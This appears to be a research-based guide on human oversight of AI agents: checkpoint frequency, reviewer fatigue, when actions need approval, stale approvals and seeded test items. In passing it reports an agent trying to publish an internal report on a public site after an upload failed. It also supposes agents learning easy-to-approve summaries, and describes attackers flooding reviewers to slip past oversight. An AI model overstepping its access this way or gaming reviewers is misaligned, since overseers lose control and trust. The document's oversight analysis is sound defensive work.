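A simpler formula applies if a rejected check sends the agent all the way back to the previous one. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, show that if mistakes are rare and checks are fairly cheap, the best number of steps between checks is roughly

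$$k \approx \sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of a check, in steps}}{\text{chance of a mistake per step}}}$$

If a check takes as much work as one step and 1% of steps go wrong, the agent should stop about every ten steps. Cutting the error rate to 0.25% only doubles the interval, to about twenty steps. Zhao and colleagues tested their approach on chains of 16 calculations by GPT-6 Astra, which got 4.9% of steps wrong. Their rule called for a check every four steps, and on 100 new chains this policy took the least work of those that met the reliability target. But the checks relied on a program that worked out what each block of steps should do, which a person reviewing a trip or a code change doesn't have.

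### Less time, for people who caught the mistake

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule on 48 people from a university community. Each oversaw a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played the cooking game Overcooked. They supervised each kind of task once with the model's intermediate checks and once with only a final check.

| Task | Steps | Chance that a step goes right, used to set the schedule | Time saved by intermediate checks |
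|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 7.5% |
| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 15.6% |

Overall, people finished in 229 seconds on average with intermediate checks, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds they took with a single final check. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred intermediate checks and seven preferred a final check. Nobody tried checking every step, so the study doesn't show how people would rank that.

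The saving came almost entirely from early mistakes. Intermediate checks saved about 29% when the mistake was early and 2% when it was in the middle, but added 4.5% when it was late. Every run in the comparison contained a mistake, but at the reliabilities in the table, about a third of real runs would contain none. The extra checks would save nothing in those runs, so the average saving in ordinary use would probably be smaller than 13.54%.

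The exact placement of checks may also matter less than their number. In simulations of the same tasks, the model's schedule was only slightly faster than the best schedule with randomly placed checks. This may be because every step in a task was equally likely to fail. Placement should matter more in tasks like the five-step example, where the risky steps come first.

The study measured time and preferences, not how often people overlooked a mistake. The model treats every confirmed step as correct, and after a later failure the user searches only the steps since the last confirmation. In the earlier eight-person study, participants failed to identify an existing mistake in 5 of 40 tasks. In three of those, they could see that the result was wrong but couldn't find where it first went wrong.

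Speed is a poor goal if the reviewer can miss mistakes. A reviewer who approved everything would finish the five-step task in two units of time instead of 7.5, because she would never diagnose or redo anything. The model also measures mistakes only in lost time, so a wrong item in a cart and a deleted database differ only in how long they take to fix. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding factors such as money and risk, and requiring a check before high-stakes actions no matter how reliable the agent seems.

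### When more requests let more danger through

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who gets worse as she does more reviews. The simulation uses 125 actions by coding agents, many deliberately hard to judge. Turan labeled 42 actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as requiring a block, and counted the last two groups (83 actions) as dangerous.

An automatic guard gives each action a risk score. If the score reaches a threshold, the guard escalates the action, which means passing it to a person. Otherwise the action runs without review. The probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action depends on ℓ, the number of reviews so far, and on her capacity *C*:

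$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\ \ell - C)\big)$$

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything in her first 25 reviews. Her catch rate then drops by two percentage points per review until it reaches 20% at the 65th, and stays there.

| Capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that pass at that share | Dangerous actions that pass if all are escalated |
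|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, escalating 80 of the 125 actions lets through about 35 dangerous ones. Escalating all 125 lets through about 47, even though every action is then reviewed. The 45 extra requests tire the reviewer, so she misses dangerous actions she would otherwise have caught.

An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by making an agent send many harmless requests before a malicious one. In Turan's simulation, a guard that escalates 88% of routine actions lets the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. If the guard escalates 26% of them, the reviewer doesn't tire for about 100 harmless actions.

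All of this follows from the assumption that the reviewer's catch rate falls as she sees more requests. If it stayed constant, escalating everything would catch the most, because she would have a chance to stop every dangerous action and reviewing harmless ones would not make her miss more of the dangerous ones.

The result also depends on the order of the requests. If the reviewer sees the 80 riskiest actions first and then the other 45, she does just as well on the first 80 as if they were the only ones, and even when exhausted she catches a fifth of any dangerous actions among the rest. In that case, escalating everything lets through no more dangerous actions than escalating only those 80. A company could sort requests this way under asynchronous review, but with blocking approval they arrive whenever the agent needs an answer.

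Turan acknowledges these limits and describes the result as a reason to study real reviewers. The percentages also need careful interpretation, because 52 of the 83 "dangerous" actions only needed approval. For example, one kind discards work that the developer hasn't yet shared, and approving it isn't a mistake if she meant to discard that work.

### How steep is the decline?

The conclusion depends heavily on the size of the decline. The table below applies four possible catch rates to Turan's 125 actions. To favor selective escalation as much as possible, it assumes all 80 selectively escalated actions are dangerous. When all 125 are escalated, it assumes the dangerous ones are spread evenly through the queue.

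| Reviewer's catch rate | Caught if 80 are escalated | Caught if all 125 are escalated |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, falling to 20% (Turan, capacity 25) | 52 of 83 | 40 of 83 |
| 78%, falling to 66% over 100 reviews | 59 of 83 | 59 of 83 |
| 17%, falling to 5% over 50 reviews | 7 of 83 | 6 of 83 |
| 60% throughout | 48 of 83 | 50 of 83 |

Selective escalation has a large advantage only when the curve starts high and falls steeply. With the other curves, even a perfect choice of which actions to escalate hardly changes the number caught, although it still saves the reviewer 45 decisions.

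The 78% and 66% in the curve come from a published result for radiologists reading mammograms. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) uses that result to check its simulations against real behavior. The paper describes training software to divide work between an AI and a person who tires. In the simulations, the person improves during a warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve. The much larger English and Norwegian screening studies found even less decline in detection.

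The curve from 17% to 5% resembles the results for Anthropic's paid testers, with a straight line connecting the early and late figures. Even if answering prompts caused the whole decline, detection was already far from perfect at the start.

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which people made 409,000 decisions about an agent's commands. They missed fewer threats after the first few commands, then more toward the end. Players who finished few commands and players who finished many all got worse near the end of their own game. If the number of decisions were the cause, the decline should have begun after about the same number for everyone. The clock running out, which the game's developer also suggests, therefore seems a better explanation. About a third of the commands were threats, far more than in ordinary work.

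Whether reviewers habituate over weeks or months is a separate question. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code from AI agents and reports that the approval rate rose with experience. But the agents may have improved, or reviewers may have learned which changes were safe, so the rise doesn't show that the catch rate fell.

To test Turan's curve, researchers would have to put known dangerous requests at random points in a session and measure the catch rate at each. Near-perfect detection for the first few dozen requests followed by a collapse would support the curve, while a low catch rate from the start or a slow decline would count against it. Researchers would also have to vary how long reviewers rest, because Turan's simulated reviewer never recovers.

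### If the person at the checkpoint can miss mistakes

A mistake missed at a checkpoint does extra damage, because the user now believes the work so far is correct. Checkpointing in computing has the same weakness. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) explains that a program can safely return to a saved state because a verification comes right before the save. If the verification can miss errors, the saved state may be wrong.

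To illustrate with the five-step task, suppose the reviewer catches 60% of wrong results and never rejects a correct one. When she rejects a result, the agent redoes every step since the previous check, and she never reopens steps she has confirmed.

At the check after step 2, the work is right 49% of the time and wrong 51% of the time. She accepts all of the correct work and 40% of the wrong work, which is 20.4% of all attempts. Using the formula for imperfect checks from Zhao and colleagues, the share of accepted work that is wrong is

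$$\frac{0.204}{0.49 + 0.204} = 29\%$$

So there is a 29% chance that the "confirmed" starting point for step 3 contains a mistake. Doing the same for every check gives these results for finished tasks:

| Checks | Finished tasks with an undetected mistake |
|---|---|
| Only after step 5 | 46% |
| After steps 2 and 5 | 42% |
| After every step | 39% |

With this reviewer, the fastest schedule leaves more mistakes than checking every step does. If the reviewer were perfect, all three figures would be zero and the user could choose the fastest schedule.

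However, the table assumes that she catches 60% of mistakes on every schedule. Twenty such tasks require at least 20 checks with the first schedule, 40 with the second and 100 with the third. If checking every step lowers her catch rate from 60% to 56%, it loses its advantage over two checks. If her rate falls to 50%, checking every step leaves mistakes in 46% of tasks, no better than a single check at the end.

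Frequent checks could also raise the catch rate, because each one covers less material. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people spent 38% less time on each confirmation when there were intermediate checks, because they had fewer steps to consider. No study has measured catch rates on different schedules, so it is unknown whether reviewing less material at a time helps more than the extra interruptions hurt.

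The reviewer can catch more mistakes if she is willing to reopen work she has already confirmed. Suppose that she checks after steps 2 and 5, and that the final check has a 60% chance of catching a mistake anywhere in the task. If she finds one, the agent starts again from the beginning. The share of finished tasks with an undetected mistake then drops from 42% to 32%, but the agent repeats more work. This assumes that her second look is independent of the first, though she may well overlook the same thing twice. The agent must also be able to undo its earlier steps, so this works if it has added an item to a shopping cart but not if it has sent an email.

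## Which agent actions should wait for approval and which can be reviewed later?

An agent should wait for approval when its action could cause serious harm that would be irreversible by the time of a later review. Most other actions can go ahead and be reviewed later. Waiting helps only if the reviewer can recognize the danger from the information shown and has few enough requests to read each one.

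### Six ways to arrange approval

The simplest design is to require approval for every action. In April 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that 15 of 21 agent products asked users to approve individual operations. Claude Code's manual mode works this way for most edits, commands and network access, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Some developers confusingly call a similar design "asynchronous", even though the approval still blocks the agent. In *Sema Code* (2026), the software can send the request to a chat app or a web page, but the agent stays paused until someone answers.

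Claude Code's plan mode puts an approval step at the start of the task. The agent explores the code and writes a plan, and normally can't edit anything until the user approves it. The user can then leave the individual steps to auto mode or approve each edit. But an agent can depart from a good plan. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that some treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done.

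A third design holds one action while the agent does other work. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models this for clarifying questions, not approvals. An agent that lacks information sends a question and continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer, such as collecting supplier prices. If it finds the answer in existing records first, it withdraws the question. An agent waiting for approval to pay one invoice could likewise reconcile the others, if it can identify which steps depend on the payment.

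Staging lets an agent finish a set of changes before any of them takes effect. With *AgentClick* (2026), the agent submits email drafts, plans and code to a web page where a person can edit them before approving. Pull requests also stage code changes. Anthropic reports that agents in auto mode at Adobe build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and that engineers receive finished pull requests. A reviewer can see how staged changes fit together, but a large batch has the same problems as a large code change.

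An agent can also act immediately and rely on someone to undo its mistakes. Claude Code's accept-edits mode lets it change files in the working folder, and the user reviews the changes afterwards. The mode also lets it delete files in that folder with the `rm` command. If the user never saved a deleted file to the project's history, she may have no copy to restore.

Finally, an automatic check can decide most cases and escalate some. By default, the classifier in auto mode blocks actions such as production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage and merges of pull requests that no person has approved. The agent then usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

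An automatic check that escalates only its low-confidence decisions will miss the mistakes it makes with high confidence. Yan built a program that sorts an agent's tools by consequence, such as spending or deleting, and simulated rules that blocked one category at a time. The program failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Sending its low-confidence decisions to a person reduced this only to 11%, because most of its mistakes were high-confidence decisions, and raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%.

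The designs differ most when the reviewer is away:

| Design | If nobody looks for two hours | Likely way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for every action | The agent stands idle | The reviewer stops reading |
| Approval of a plan | The agent waits to start, or works unwatched if it already has approval | The harmful step isn't in the plan |
| Held action | Other work continues | The facts change before the decision |
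| Staged changes | Drafts build up | The batch becomes too large to read |
| Undo and later review | Actions take effect | The harm is done before anyone looks |
| Automatic check | Most actions run and a few wait | The check misses a danger and nobody else sees it |

### How late is too late?

Suppose a blocking reviewer catches 14% of harmful actions, about the rate among Anthropic's testers. A second reviewer looks at finished work and catches 60%, but some of the harm has already happened by then. Using the half-life formula from content moderation, later review prevents more harm if

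$$0.6 \times 2^{-d/h} > 0.14, \quad\text{which means}\quad \frac{d}{h} < \log_2\frac{0.6}{0.14} \approx 2.1$$

where *d* is the review delay and *h* is the half-life of the harm.

| Review delay | Harm prevented by later review | Harm prevented by the 14% blocking reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Half of one half-life | 42% | 14% |
| 1 half-life | 30% | 14% |
| 2.1 half-lives | 14% | 14% |
| 3 half-lives | 7.5% | 14% |
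| Any delay, if harm is instant | 0% | 14% |

If an agent puts a wrong price on a website and half the remaining harm occurs each day, a reviewer who checks afterward has about 50 hours before she does worse than one who checks before the price goes live. If half the remaining harm occurs every ten minutes, she has 21 minutes.

The 60% is an assumption, because no experiment has measured how many harmful agent actions people catch afterwards. In the experiment on single functions, programmers fixed 39% of silent defects in an agent's finished code. At that rate, the break-even delay is about 1.5 half-lives.

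These figures apply to harm that builds up gradually. When an action can be undone for a fixed period, such as the hosting company's 48 hours, the reviewer only has to check it before that period ends.

The result also reverses if the blocking reviewer is careful enough to have an 80% catch rate. She then prevents more harm than the 60% reviewer, even if the later review happens immediately. A company can also use both reviewers. If the 14% reviewer decides first and the 60% reviewer looks after one half-life, together they prevent about 40% of the harm, assuming the second is no worse at spotting what the first missed.

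### What waiting and refusing cost

Preventing more harm doesn't settle the matter, because blocking approval also delays good actions and stops some of them. Blocking is worth its cost compared with later review when

$$p\,H\,(b - r s) > W + (1-p)\,f\,F$$

On the left, *p* is the chance that an action is harmful, *H* is the harm it would do, *b* and *r* are the catch rates of blocking review and later review, and *s* is the share of harm that can still be prevented at the later review. On the right, *W* is the loss from waiting, *f* is the false alarm rate and *F* is the loss from refusing a harmless action. The formula assumes that both reviews take equally long and that wrongly undoing a harmless action later causes no loss.

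Suppose one action in 200 is harmful, waiting costs the equivalent of 2 minutes of work per action, and the blocking reviewer refuses 5% of harmless actions, which costs 10 minutes each time. The later reviewer again catches 60%. Blocking is then worthwhile only if a harmful action would destroy at least this much work:

| Blocking reviewer | If later review can still prevent half the harm | If harm is instant and permanent |
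|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% | 17 hours | 10 hours |
| Catches 14% | Never worthwhile | 60 hours |

An action that could permanently destroy a month's work should wait for approval, even if the reviewer would usually miss the danger. If someone can partly reverse the action, reviewing it later is better than having that reviewer approve it first, however large the harm.

An agent loses less time if it does other work while an action waits for approval. If the loss is 0.2 minutes instead of 2, the careful reviewer's threshold falls from 17 hours to less than 5. Wrongful refusals can then become the larger loss. Volunteers using the consequence screen tested by Hossain and colleagues refused 14.2% of harmless requests. At that rate, a reviewer would refuse about 28 harmless actions for every harmful one that arrived. In some jobs delay is itself dangerous, which is why the hospital trial of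 a blocking prescription window ended early.

### The argument over prompts

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. The user must judge plans, commands and results that arrive faster than she can follow, while pursuing her own goal. As the agent takes over more of the work, she gets less practice and understands the situation less well, so she is least prepared to intervene when intervention is most needed. Bainbridge (1983) called this an irony of automation.

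They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains agents on users' approvals, a tired user's quick "yes" counts as a success. The agents might then learn to write confident, oversimplified summaries that are easy to approve, which would make careful review even rarer.

This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot. It doesn't show that approving agent actions causes lasting damage to judgment. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives users a page to evaluate, while an agent requires them to authorize an action. That makes the task harder, but doesn't prove that people can't learn it. However, a third of the practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said they had become less careful with permission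 requests over time.

Developers can also fix a weakness in an automatic check for every user at once, which they can't do with human reviewers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

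The case for keeping people involved depends on what only the user knows. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* argues that instructions are rarely precise, and that no model can recover a preference the user never expressed. The instruction "Fix this bug" doesn't specify whether an agent may change the company's login system. An attacker who can manipulate the agent with planted text may also manipulate a model that checks the agent's actions. By contrast, a user who writes a rule or refuses an action expresses her intent directly.

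The same paper treats the popularity of approval prompts as evidence that they work, but their popularity shows only what companies chose to build. The paper's count also predates August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans, leaving most decisions to a model. A click on a prompt expresses the user's intent only if she has thought about the request.

The two sides overlap. Mitchell and colleagues want explicit approval before consequential steps, automatic checks where no judgment is needed, and related changes grouped for review. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* also calls for combining automatic filtering with human judgment. Under both proposals, people would make fewer decisions, and only those where their judgment adds something.

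Many developers already work somewhat like this. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in mid-2025 rarely watched agents run and mostly reviewed their work afterwards. Many split work into small tasks, partly to make that review easier. One developer read every line of code that would join a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so other workplaces may differ.

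In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 73.9% of practitioners said they manually review an agent's changes, and 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect it when necessary. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. But 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 56.1% would never give it full administrative control of a machine. One interviewee relied on backups and version control to recover from mistakes, and preferred to delete files personally when deletion was justified.

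### A rule for choosing

Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically, medium-risk ones run with a notice to the operator, and high-risk or irreversible ones need approval. This is a sensible start, but it would require approval for a one-line thank-you email, which is irreversible but almost harmless. The tiers also don't account for whether the reviewer can recognize the danger.

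The break-even calculations suggest asking these questions in order:

1. **Will someone look while most of the serious harm is still preventable?** If so, or if the worst outcome is trivial, let the action run. Schedule any review before the harm spreads or the undo window closes.
2. **If not, can the company change the action so that it becomes reversible?** A draft, a separate copy or a delayed deletion may do. The company can then review the result before it becomes final.
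3. **If the action must be final, can a reviewer see what makes it dangerous?** If so, require blocking approval. If not, provide the missing evidence or forbid the action.
4. **Can the reviewer read every request of this kind carefully?** If not, narrow the category, add reviewers or leave routine cases to an automatic check.

Whether an agent should wait for approval depends on the particular action as well as the tool. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes software that raises an action's risk level if it affects more than ten items, overwrites published content or has no undo path, and lowers the level if it affects only one item. The tool can also show a preview before changing anything, so a reviewer might see that a request to "remove old customers" covers 4,000 people.

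The evidence can also be incomplete. The monitor built by Hossain and colleagues labels an action "unknown" when it can't trace where a file's contents came from. In their tests, it blocked these actions as well as clear violations. A person shouldn't have to guess in such cases, because her approval adds little if she has no more information than the software.

### Four actions

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Suggested arrangement |
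|---|---|---|
| Editing a file under version control | Yes, if the earlier version was saved | Let it run and review the changes before release |
| Emailing a client | Not once the client has read it | Hold it as a draft |
| Paying a supplier | Sometimes, with difficulty | Hold the exact payment for approval |
| Deleting a production database | Only with a backup or delayed deletion | Forbid by default, or require approval and a recovery period |

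A developer can review an agent's file edits later if the agent works in a private copy of the code, because the old version remains available and the edits harm nobody until someone runs or releases them. Reviewing the finished change also gives her better evidence than reviewing each edit in advance, since she can run tests and see how the edits fit together. Asking her for approval 30 times would mostly use up her attention. A reviewer still needs to approve the release, and any work not saved to the project's history needs a backup before the agent overwrites it.

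**Emailing a client.** A client may read an email within a minute, and if it reveals another customer's prices, a correction can't undo that. Holding the draft for approval does little harm because the agent can do other work and most emails can wait an hour. The reviewer can see the recipient and the wording, but she also needs to know where any attachment came from, as in the invoice example. If the agent sends hundreds of appointment reminders a day, a company could approve the template once, have software check names and dates, and review a sample later.

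**Paying a supplier.** Payments should usually wait for approval because getting money back can require the recipient's cooperation, and a fraudster won't cooperate. Invoices usually allow days or weeks for payment, so the agent can prepare the payment and work on other tasks while it waits. The approval screen should compare the amount and bank account with the order and the supplier's previous payments. If there are too many payments to review, the company could let small, regular ones to an unchanged account go through automatically and have the reviewer check only new accounts and unusual amounts.

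**Deleting a production database** should wait for approval because, as with PocketOS, later review would come too late without a means of recovery. Most agents never need this power and shouldn't have it. When a deletion is necessary, a person should see the database's name, its current use and the state of its backups, and perhaps type the name to approve. An approval prompt isn't enough, since about one in ten dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment would have passed both the testers and the classifier. A recovery period would limit the damage from commands that get through.

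### When an approval goes stale

If an agent can wait hours for an answer, the software has to make sure that the agent does only what the person approved and that the approval still makes sense when the action runs.

An approval should apply to one exact action. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes software that puts each proposed action into a standard form and calculates a hash, a short code that identifies the action. The software attaches the approval to that hash and won't run an action whose hash doesn't match. Two requests to send the same email get the same hash even if their details are in a different order. If the agent changes the recipient after approval, the hash changes and the agent has to ask again.

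The fingerprint also has to cover the material the action uses. Suppose a user approves sending report.csv at 10:00, and the agent adds customer addresses to the file at 10:10. A fingerprint of the request alone would still match, because the file name and recipient are the same. Including the file's contents in the fingerprint would catch the change. *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an approval decision protects only the execution paths that check it.

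Conditions can change while an action waits for approval. Fatmi's software also records which version of the company's rules applied and a fingerprint of the system's state. In his example, the software blocks an email awaiting a person's decision if the state has changed or the rules have become stricter. A fingerprint of everything in a busy company would change so often that hardly any approval would remain valid, so developers have to choose which facts to include. For a branch deletion, these might be the latest change to the branch and who is using it. For a payment, they would include the supplier's bank details and whether the invoice is still unpaid. The software should check these facts in the same operation as the action, or a colleague could change something between the two.

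Requests and approvals should also expire. If there is a 2% chance each hour that an important fact changes, 15% of requests will be out of date after eight hours, and 73% after a 64-hour weekend. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the software falls back on a safe default. For most actions that default should be refusal, since an unanswered request isn't consent. But sometimes doing nothing is also harmful, such as when a failed payment system needs restarting. A company should decide in advance who can approve those actions and what happens if nobody answers.

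An agent should be able to tell an expired request from a refused one. If the reviewer refuses a payment because the invoice looks false, the agent shouldn't try another way to pay it. If the request expired because the reviewer was on a plane, the agent can check the facts and ask again. *Let the Agent Do It?* makes the related recommendation that users be able to reject a single action without ruling out the whole approach.

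Pending requests also have to be preserved through a restart, or a server update at midnight could erase the requests waiting for morning review. *SemaClaw* (2026) saves the tool's name, the proposed details and the agent's reasons for the request. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a central store that registers each request, notifies the right person and uses the answer to continue the agent's run.

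A restart can also make an agent repeat an action. Suppose it pays a supplier and the server fails before recording the payment. When the server restarts, the request still looks approved and unpaid. Pan and Hou prevent this with an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving system recognize a repeated request and ignore it. In a test of his own software on one computer, Fatmi used the action's fingerprint for the same purpose and sent a million copies of one request through 64 simultaneous processes. The action never ran twice. A fingerprint can also be too strict and block a legitimate payment. Two monthly payments of the same amount to the same supplier may both be genuine, so the fingerprint should include the invoice number.

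## How can an organisation tell whether its reviewers still catch anything?

An organization can put known bad requests into the queue and count how many its reviewers stop. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. Ordinary records can't replace such tests, because they don't show which approvals were mistakes.

### What the logs leave out

Suppose a team decides 2,000 requests in a month and refuses 60. A manager rechecks the refusals and finds that 4 stopped something dangerous. To calculate the catch rate, she also needs to know how many of the 1,940 approved requests were dangerous. If 6 were, the team caught 40%, but if 36 were, it caught 10%. She could recheck 200 approvals chosen at random, but if only 6 approvals were dangerous, her sample has a 52% chance of containing none of them.

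The reviewers themselves can't tell the organisation whether they still catch anything. Peltier and Becker (2017) point out in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* that people who search for rare dangers at work can't know how often they have missed one.

The usual measures are still useful for spotting trouble:

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
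| Approval rate | A reviewer who never refuses anything | Whether the approvals were right |
| Decision time | Decisions too fast for anyone to have read the request | Whether a slow reviewer was reading or answering email |
| Queue age | Requests arriving faster than reviewers can decide them | Whether a short queue comes from good staffing or careless clicking |
| Reversals | Some approvals that turned out to be mistakes | Mistakes that nobody has noticed |

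A rise in reversals is especially easy to misread. If a team reverses two approvals in May and six in June, its reviewers may be missing more mistakes, or someone may have started checking the backups and finding mistakes that used to go unnoticed.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, suggest also tracking how often reviewers edit what the agent proposes. An edit is a good sign that someone read the proposal. But a reviewer can correct the wording of an email without noticing that it is going to the wrong client.

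### Projected weapons in real luggage

A **seeded test item** is a known bad item that an organisation places among the items under review to measure how often reviewers catch such items. Airports use a form of this called **threat image projection**, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener presses the button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was a projected one. If so, she examines the scan again without it, because the bag could also contain a real weapon. If not, a colleague searches the bag.

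*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1,199,838 of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. To check whether the scores reflected real detection, the study compared them with results from about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79% of those items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on projected threats had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

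However, the projected threats were easier to catch than the real ones, so an organisation shouldn't expect a screener who scores 90% to find 90% of real weapons. An earlier study found that about a third of such images looked unrealistic. The evidence that the scores predict real performance is also mixed, since an earlier analysis by other researchers found that they correlated with covert test results in one dataset but not in a second.

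Scores at the European airport rose over the four years. Screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have begun to recognize the images. The airport had two image libraries, each with about 250 objects shown from four angles, and the average screener took 345 tests every six months, so she would see the same object about every nine months. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, which may have been too few to keep screeners from recognizing them.

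The system also didn't measure false alarms. Some airport systems can, because they show complete images of stored bags with and without weapons. A company testing agent approvals could include requests it knows to be harmless, or have someone recheck the real requests that reviewers refused.

### Do test items improve detection?

Airports also use projected threats to keep screeners alert, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. The study by Buser and colleagues can't show whether this works, since it had no comparison group of screeners who never saw projected threats.

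Laboratory experiments suggest that it matters when test items appear and whether people get feedback. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including making them respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one increased detection. In that method, people did long runs with rare targets and no feedback, interrupted by short runs in which targets were frequent and people were told whether each answer was right. They then caught more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

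Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that people seem to use the short runs to estimate how common targets are, then carry this estimate into the longer runs, where nothing corrects it.

An online experiment by Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, shows how long such an effect can last. People judged sets of 80 skin images, deciding whether each showed a cancer or a harmless mole. Either 50% or 20% were cancers, and some sets came with feedback:

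| Previous set | Effect on the next set |
|---|---|
| 50% cancers, with feedback | People were readier to report cancer |
| 20% cancers, with feedback | People were less ready to report cancer |
| Either, without feedback | No clear effect |

The effect was as strong in the second half of the next set as in the first, and it showed no sign of fading even when people waited more than a day. But the previous set had little or no effect on d′, the measure of how well people could tell cancers from moles.

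For agent approvals, this could be a poor trade. The reviewer with a d′ of 2.49 catches 70% of dangerous requests and refuses 2.5% of harmless ones. If a short run of test items makes her strict enough to catch 80%, she will also refuse 5% of harmless ones. With 10 dangerous requests in 1,000, she stops one more dangerous request and refuses about 25 more harmless ones. That is worthwhile if the dangerous request would delete a database, but not if it would send a badly worded email.

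Giving reviewers occasional test items with feedback on a steady basis could even make them catch less. In Wolfe's experiment, feedback on sets with fewer cancers made people less willing to report a cancer, probably because most of the mistakes they learned about were false alarms. An approval queue with one test item per hundred requests has far fewer targets than those sets did. A company that wants to improve detection should therefore try short runs of frequent test items, and measure the result with occasional test items that give no immediate feedback.

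There may also be better uses of the same effort. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) reports that inserting test cases into simulated breast screening didn't improve sensitivity compared with having two people screen.

### How many test items are needed

With few test items, the measured catch rate can be far from the true one. Here are the results for reviewers who catch 15% of them:

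| Caught | 95% interval for the true catch rate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 20 | 3% to 38% |
| 15 of 100 | 9% to 24% |
| 30 of 200 | 10% to 21% |
| 150 of 1,000 | 13% to 17% |

A manager can't tell from 20 test items whether her reviewers catch more than a third of dangerous requests or almost none, but after 200 she knows that they miss most of them.

Suppose each developer answers 50 requests a day and one in a hundred is a test. A team of 20 developers would complete 200 tests in 20 working days, but a single developer would need 400 working days. Companies should therefore measure teams before they score individuals. When a score affects someone's job, Buser and colleagues recommend that at least 80% of the variation in scores reflect real differences between people. At the European airport, reaching that level took an average of 214 tests per screener. The number rose as the tests became too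 easy, because nearly everyone then had a high score.

The intervals in the table assume that each test is independent. If half the team reads nothing, or the company uses the same five test items 40 times each, 200 tests provide less information than the table suggests. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommend using a large library of representative threats and accounting for how difficult each one is.

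### Finding out where detection drops

A single average catch rate can hide the conditions in which reviewers miss the most. Reviewers who catch 25% of test items at their desks and 5% on their phones may average 15%, and better training would help them less than keeping serious requests off the phone. The organisation therefore needs to split its results by position in the session, batch size, delay and channel.

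Splitting existing records isn't enough, because these conditions go together. Requests answered by phone may also be the ones that arrive at night, after a long wait. The software should instead choose the conditions for each test item at random:

- **Position.** The software can give each session one test item, randomly placed 5th or 50th. The company should compare only sessions with at least 50 requests, because people who get that far may differ from the rest.
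- **Batch size.** Reviewers receive either 5 or 20 finished changes at a time, with a test item at a random place in the batch.
- **Delay.** The software shows a test request immediately or holds it for 40 minutes. It must also hold some harmless requests, or reviewers will learn that an old request is probably a test.
- **Channel.** A test request goes to the reviewer's phone or to her desk. Some ordinary requests must go each way too.

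Each test item should appear under every condition, so that easy items don't make one condition look better. Real requests with serious consequences should stay out of the experiment, since reviewers will presumably catch less under some conditions.

The company can use the same 210 test items to study all four conditions. With two options each, the conditions make 16 combinations, which leaves only about 13 items per combination. But half of all the items go to phones and half to desks, whatever their other conditions, so the company can compare 105 with 105, and it can do the same for each of the other three conditions. This gives about an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 17% to 5%, the size of the drop among Anthropic's testers. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% would take almost 400 items on each side.

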